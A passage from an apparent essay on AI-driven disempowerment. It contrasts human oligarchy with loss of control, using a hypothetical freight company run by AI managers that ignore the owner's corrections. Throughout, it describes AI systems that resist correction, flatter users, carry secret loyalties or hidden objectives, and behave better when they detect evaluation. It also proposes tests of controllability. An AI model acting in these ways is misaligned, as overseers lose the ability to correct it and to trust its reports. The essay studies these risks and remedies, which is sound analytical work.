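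Greenblatt replies that shareholders and board members want to keep their power, so they will at least ask an AI whether a new arrangement would disempower them before they accept it. Kulveit imagines an AI that answers yes, then explains that it can't help its user overhaul the government because that would be against the law. The AI is honest and obeys its rules, but the user is no better able to do anything about the problem.

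Greenblatt still seems right about a sole owner who has a loyal AI and the legal right to change her company's rules, since she can act on the AI's advice without anyone's permission. Kulveit's example is more convincing about people inside large institutions, where the AI isn't directed by what any single user wants.

### Davidson's case against himself

Davidson tried to build the strongest version of the view he rejects, and found it more convincing than he had expected. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms that adapt AI for particular markets. Their AI systems don't seek power, but they don't quite serve people either. Companies gain by using them anyway, and people adopt beliefs that make this seem reasonable. Some decide it isn't their place to judge an AI that wants to make paperclips. Others say they don't care what happens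 in 20 years. Eventually anyone who wants to compete has to use AI systems that give them a little of what they want and take more than 99 per cent for the systems' own aims.

There are hundreds of people who could stop this, and they distrust one another. They aren't about to die, so the danger doesn't feel urgent. One country's AI can't check whether another country's AI will keep a promise without inspecting how that AI was trained, and the other country won't allow the inspection because it can't check the inspector. This part of the story involves misalignment, so it doesn't contradict his main claim.

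He then tries to show how this could happen even if alignment were solved. AI developers could build truthful systems but stop offering them, because those systems say embarrassing things about their developers. Customers prefer flattery, and governments prefer AI that praises their motives. Eventually even the developers believe what their products say. A few people still want the truth and could use loyal AI to protect their share of the world's wealth, but that share might be under 1 per cent, and they would lose any vote.

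Davidson thinks this danger is coherent but not large. AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, which might make it truthful elsewhere, and the developers' own employees would have strong reasons to want honest answers. He also doubts that mildly misaligned AI would stay that way. With millions of fast AI researchers working on alignment for years, he expects its aims to become either much closer to people's or bad enough to bring back the danger of AI that seeks power. If the owner in version C had a few of these researchers, they might find the tonnage target in an afternoon, provided they wanted to help and she thought to ask.

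Davidson's strongest case assumes that power is still spread among many people. He found it hard to see how a small elite would lose its power once everyone else had lost theirs, because a few dozen people can talk and make a deal. If he is right, thousands of separate owners are more likely to lose control together than a handful of oligarchs. The owners who lasted longest would then be safer partly because there were so few of them, but their safety would not help the hill towns.

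## What depends on whether the risk is called oligarchy or loss of control?

A government that wanted to protect the hill towns could buy out the freight company's owner and divide her shares equally among the towns' 2,000 residents. Suppose the company makes $4 million a year. In version A the residents get $2,000 each and keep their deliveries, because the managers do what the owners want. In version B they get the money and have a fair chance of saving the route if enough of them complain. In version C they get $2,000 each in a good year, and the lorries still go wherever there is most freight to carry. They could spend the money on another carrier if there were one, but owning the company gives them no more say over its routes than they had as customers.

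The policy therefore spreads power only if the owner had power to begin with. People who call the danger oligarchy will tend to think of policies like this one, while those who call it loss of control will think of others.

### Remedies for an oligarchy

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) considers what to do if a few people can steer advanced AI. He describes what he calls a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. Feudal lords needed peasants and factory owners needed workers, but people who own advanced AI and robots may need neither. They would then have no material reason to pay for schools, hospitals or a basic income for everyone else. Carvalho proposes stronger competition policy, choosing some legislators by lot, and national AI systems for democracies outside the United States.

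Regulators usually ask whether a merger will harm consumers. Carvalho wants them to ask as well how much of the economy one person controls, which can be far more than she owns. In his example, somebody buys 51 per cent of a company worth $100 billion. That company buys 51 per cent of ten companies worth $10 billion each, and each of those buys 51 per cent of ten more worth $1 billion each. She has a majority at every level, so she controls 111 companies, which Carvalho values at $300 billion in total. Her claim on their profits shrinks at each level:

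0.51 × 100 + 0.51² × 100 + 0.51³ × 100 ≈ $90 billion

She controls everything with about 30 per cent of the rights to the cash. But the calculation assumes that whoever can outvote the other shareholders decides what a company does. If managers like those in version C ran all 111 companies, breaking up the pyramid would take away her right to dismiss them but would not give anyone control of the lorries.

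Breaking up companies might even make a loss of control more likely, by adding to the competitive pressure in Critch's "production web". Five freight companies with thin margins would have more reason to stop checking their managers than one monopolist with wide margins. Competition among the suppliers of AI is more clearly useful. Carvalho wants people and firms to be able to switch easily from a distorted AI system to a better one. The owner in version C needs this too, but switching would help only if the suppliers' systems don't all share the same fault.

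Taxation runs into difficulties even in an oligarchy. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory and converts it to make household robots. The robots grow the family's food and do its cleaning, so the family no longer sells cars or pays wages, and the state has few transactions left to tax. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if the state does collect taxes and share out the money, people will depend on the state while the state no longer depends on them for revenue. They compare this to countries whose governments get their revenue from oil and can ignore their citizens.

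Arbel and colleagues are more hopeful. They would address inequality through redistribution and other kinds of disempowerment through politics, since humans will still be able to vote and to regulate AI. This is a good answer if companies obey the regulations and officials can tell whether they do. But then humans still have some control through the law, so the answer partly assumes that control has not been lost.

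Choosing legislators by lot depends on a similar assumption. Carvalho admits that it would bring less expertise into the legislature, but he thinks expertise will matter less once AI can help with it, and protecting citizens from a narrow elite will matter more. But inexperienced legislators would rely heavily on their AI advisers. If nobody could check the advice, the legislators might be more independent of the rich but less able to govern.

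People who fear a loss of control often want to slow AI down instead. In July, Fortune (2026) reported on an open letter whose signatories want Washington to support tools that would let the world "pace" AI development. They are particularly worried about AI systems that design their successors faster than anyone can understand or control. They are not yet asking any company to slow down. Carvalho thinks slowing the technology would be unwise and nearly impossible.

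A remedy for one danger can also worsen the other. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours notes that a sole AI developer would have no rivals pressing it to neglect safety. But it would also have a great deal of power over everyone else, and so would any institution that could stop every company from training new models.

| Measure | If the owners can steer | If nobody can steer |
|---|---|---|
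| Giving everyone shares | Spreads income and control | Spreads income |
| Taxing profits | Reduces the owners' power to spend | Raises money, but doesn't redirect the firm |
| Breaking up large firms | Leaves each owner with less to control | May hasten the handover to AI, though customers gain alternatives |
| Legislators chosen by lot | Makes the legislature harder for owners to capture | Helps only if the legislators can still make firms obey |
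| Slowing AI development | May protect whoever is already ahead | Gives people time to find out how to correct the systems |
| Independent audits of what AI systems aim at | Can expose managers that secretly serve a few people | Can find a leftover target |
| A second carrier with different managers | Gives the towns an alternative to her terms | Keeps deliveries going while the first company does as it likes |

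### What helps in either case

The most promising measures don't require anyone to know which danger is coming. 80,000 Hours gives audits as an example, because they make it harder for either humans or AI systems to tamper with an AI's goals. An auditor looking for a secret instruction from the owner might also find the tonnage target.

Reducing people's dependence on the company helps too. Chin and colleagues argue that humanity could keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. The shopkeepers care about getting their goods. If they kept a month's stock and shared a van, they would have more control over that, whoever or whatever ran the freight company. Reducing dependence is much easier for groceries than for electricity or national defence.

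In both cases, people also need to be able to challenge a decision and get it reversed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause a catastrophe, makes this central to judging concentrated power. It argues that concentration alone doesn't establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts it has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. The hill towns could live with a powerful owner if a tribunal could order her to reopen the route and her company obeyed.

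However, it matters whose corrections the managers accept. An engineer who turned version C into version A would end the loss of control by giving all the control to the owner. The towns would benefit while this owner is alive but suffer once her greedy nephew inherits. Letting the towns or a regulator correct the managers as well would do more to prevent oligarchy, but every extra person with a veto makes it harder to change anything. Similarly, 80,000 Hours warns that government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

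### Why some people want to keep the owners in view

Carvalho begins with a television story in which a superintelligent yogurt gradually takes over the United States. He suggests that the yogurt is the human elite that AI will create, though most viewers would take it to be AI itself, and that we should ask "who controls those who control the AI". He thinks researchers have neglected this older political problem while concentrating on the technical problem of controlling AI. Solving the technical problem could leave most people in the power of whoever benefits.

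80,000 Hours also treats extreme power concentration as a separate problem, listing it among the "core problems" on its website and gradual disempowerment among the "emerging priorities". As it uses the terms, power concentration always leaves some humans in power, whereas gradual disempowerment can leave every human without it. Power concentration also includes sudden seizures of power, such as a coup by someone who controls a country's military AI. The 80,000 Hours profile keeps the two problems apart partly because some dangers arise only with human rulers. The people most willing to seize power may well be unusually cruel or selfish, and good people may become worse once nobody can remove them.

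This is a reason to study oligarchy separately, but not evidence that it is more likely. According to the same profile, though, there is no clear distinction between human and AI power concentration, and neither is obviously much worse.

Other critics object more generally to how people talk about powerful AI. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most advanced systems. Timnit Gebru, who founded the research institute DAIR, replied with three researchers who had co-written an earlier paper on language models with her. They argue that phrases such as "powerful digital minds" misattribute agency and draw attention away from the companies that build and deploy the systems (DAIR, 2023). They want those companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. They also argue that the race to build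 larger systems is a series of decisions made for profit, which regulation could change. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, likewise said that the letter's focus on long-term risks distracted from regulating companies such as Google and Microsoft.

AI agents have since made many real decisions about prices, stock and staff, so their capabilities are harder to dismiss as hype. But the critics' best point holds however capable the systems are. A newspaper that reported only that "an AI fired a worker" at Luna's shop would leave out the people at Andon Labs who had the final say.

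In version B, the same omission could leave the towns without deliveries. If everyone blames the software for closing the hill route, nobody may think of ringing the owner, who would have complained to the managers and had a good chance of saving the route.

### When naming the owners misleads

In version C the opposite mistake is worse. The shopkeepers might spend a year raising money, hiring a lawyer and campaigning to change the owner's mind, although she has agreed with them from the start. When she tells them she agrees and the route stays closed, they may conclude that she lied.

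Kulveit and colleagues think the economic debate often focuses on whether a small group of humans will gain power, and that people should also consider how much power could pass to AI systems at the expense of humans in general. Carvalho's question about who controls the controllers doesn't cover that possibility, because it has an answer only if somebody controls the AI.

Older criticisms of ownership may also fit AI-run firms badly. *Capitalism, Alienation, and the Rule of None* (Cordelli 2026) outlines the radical republican objection to capitalism, which is that ownership lets some people control the labour of others, and that those without property have to work for owners to live. The freight company has no workers for its owner to control, and the shopkeepers couldn't get jobs there. The owner may still dominate them as customers, but a critic would have to show that she can affect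 their deliveries. Cordelli offers a different critique of capitalism, which her title associates with the "rule of none".

### Answering for control she no longer has

An owner who can't reopen the route may still deserve blame for its closure. The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised a difficulty for such blame in 2004. We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about it and have enough control over it. But a machine that learns from experience may do things that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted or prevented. Matthias concluded that nobody could fairly be held responsible for some of its actions, and called this the "responsibility gap". He thought society would have to accept the gap or give up such machines, and he considered giving them up unrealistic.

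One good reply is that responsibility can begin before the harm does. A driver who is too drunk to steer has no control when he hits a cyclist, but we blame him because he was sober when he decided to drink with his car keys in his pocket. Similarly, the owner may have bought managers that she knew she could neither understand nor correct. She can be responsible for the tonnage target without having foreseen it, as long as she knew that managers like these might do something of the kind and that she would be unable to put it right.

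The reply doesn't close the gap in every case. If the supplier's tests were thorough and every expert told her the managers were safe, she took a reasonable risk and it turned out badly. Her nephew can't be responsible for the purchase, which she made when he was at school. He might be responsible for keeping the company running after he learned about the problem, if he could have shut it down without doing more harm to the other towns.

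Even where the reply succeeds, the owner has no power today. She can apologise, compensate the shopkeepers and warn other buyers, but she can't send a lorry. This affects when penalties are useful. A fine that she expects before she hands over control may lead her to keep a human dispatcher or insist on a way to change the managers' aims. If the same fine comes as a surprise ten years later, it may pay for the damage, but she can no longer make those changes.

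### One after the other, or both at once

Oligarchy and loss of control can also follow one another. 80,000 Hours' account of gradual disempowerment, which draws on Kulveit and colleagues, begins with people gaining power. A financial firm beats its rivals by letting AI trade for it, and politicians win elections with AI advisers, so others copy them. Later, a company's board tries to change direction against its AI's advice, and the share price collapses because the AI had the better strategy. Eventually, officials find they don't understand the systems behind important services well enough to change them.

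The board in this story still has a reserve power, though an expensive one, because it can get its way if it accepts the loss. The officials are worse off, because they could not get the change they wanted whatever loss they accepted. Someone who looked only at the early years would see a few firms and politicians becoming more powerful, and might propose sharing out their gains just as the control behind those gains was disappearing.

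A dictator's death could cause the same change more abruptly. 80,000 Hours points out that human dictators die, but that a government run by AI could preserve a dictator's values permanently. While she lives and can change the AI's instructions, she rules the country personally. If nobody can change them after her death, her subjects will still have to live by her wishes, which she can no longer reconsider.

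Loss of control can also come first and lead to oligarchy. Suppose thousands of firms use the same AI managers, which no owner can redirect, until one engineer at the supplier discovers how. If she keeps the method to herself, the general loss of control quickly becomes an oligarchy.

Oligarchy and loss of control can also exist together, since an owner may have power over other people but not over her own company. In version C, a good year might leave the owner rich enough to buy the local newspaper and pay for the mayor's election campaign. The mayor then does what the owner asks, but the managers do not. A limit on campaign spending would protect the towns from her influence over the mayor, but they would still need a way to correct the managers.

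It can also be hard to distinguish a company that nobody controls from one that serves someone other than its owner. 80,000 Hours describes AI systems with "secret loyalties", which appear to work as intended but further the aims of a person or small group. Researchers have trained AI systems with hidden objectives, though so far these have been basic and easy to detect. If the freight managers were secretly loyal to the supplier's chief executive, the owner would find them as unresponsive as those in version C. She might report a loss of control even though the chief executive had taken control.

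### Signs that tell the cases apart

The most direct sign that owners control a company is that its conduct changes when ownership changes or the owners give different instructions. This extends List and Spiekermann's test for explanations to the question of control. Agreement between conduct and instructions isn't enough, because the managers may have persuaded the owner to ask for what they already planned.

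The owner could avoid this problem by randomising her instructions. Suppose the company serves 40 villages once a week. She picks 20 at random and tells the managers to deliver to those on Tuesdays and the rest on Thursdays. If 18 of the Tuesday villages and 2 of the Thursday villages get Tuesday deliveries, her responsiveness score is 18/20 − 2/20 = 0.80. If the numbers are 11 and 10, the score is 0.05, and her instructions have probably made little difference.

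A high score on delivery days wouldn't prove much about the hill route, though. Managers that care only about tonnage could let her choose the day because her choice doesn't reduce it. She should repeat the test with an instruction they have a reason to resist, such as sending half-empty lorries to a few villages for a month. Managers that recognised the test might also behave better until it was over. Chin and colleagues note that Meta's safety policy already lists an AI's ability to tell when someone is evaluating it among the capabilities that could contribute to a loss of control.

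Another sign is how often an owner is right when she chooses a result and writes down the instruction she expects to produce it. Simply predicting what the company will do isn't a good guide, because an astronomer can predict an eclipse without having any power over it, and a patient has power through her surgeon without being able to predict a single cut. An owner in version C would fail this test every time, even if she learned to predict perfectly that the managers would ignore her.

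The last sign is whether interventions work and keep working. The complaint about Claudius's discount codes had no lasting effect. Comparing interventions by different people also helps. If the owner's corrections fail but the supplier's succeed, somebody has control, and a regulator should talk to the supplier.

| What an observer could check | The owners steer | Someone else steers | Nobody steers |
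|---|---|---|---|
| The owners change, or give new instructions | Conduct changes to match | Conduct stays much the same | Conduct stays much the same |
| People choose a result and say which instruction will produce it | The owners are usually right | Only the other party is usually right | Nobody is usually right |
| People try to correct a decision | The owners' corrections last | Only the other party's corrections last | No correction lasts |

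These checks would be harder to make across a whole economy. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money AI spends without supervision. Both figures would measure how far people had handed over decisions, but they could be just as high in an economy of version A companies as in one of version C. A statistical office could learn more by recording whether companies were still complying a year after a takeover, a shareholder vote or a regulator's order.
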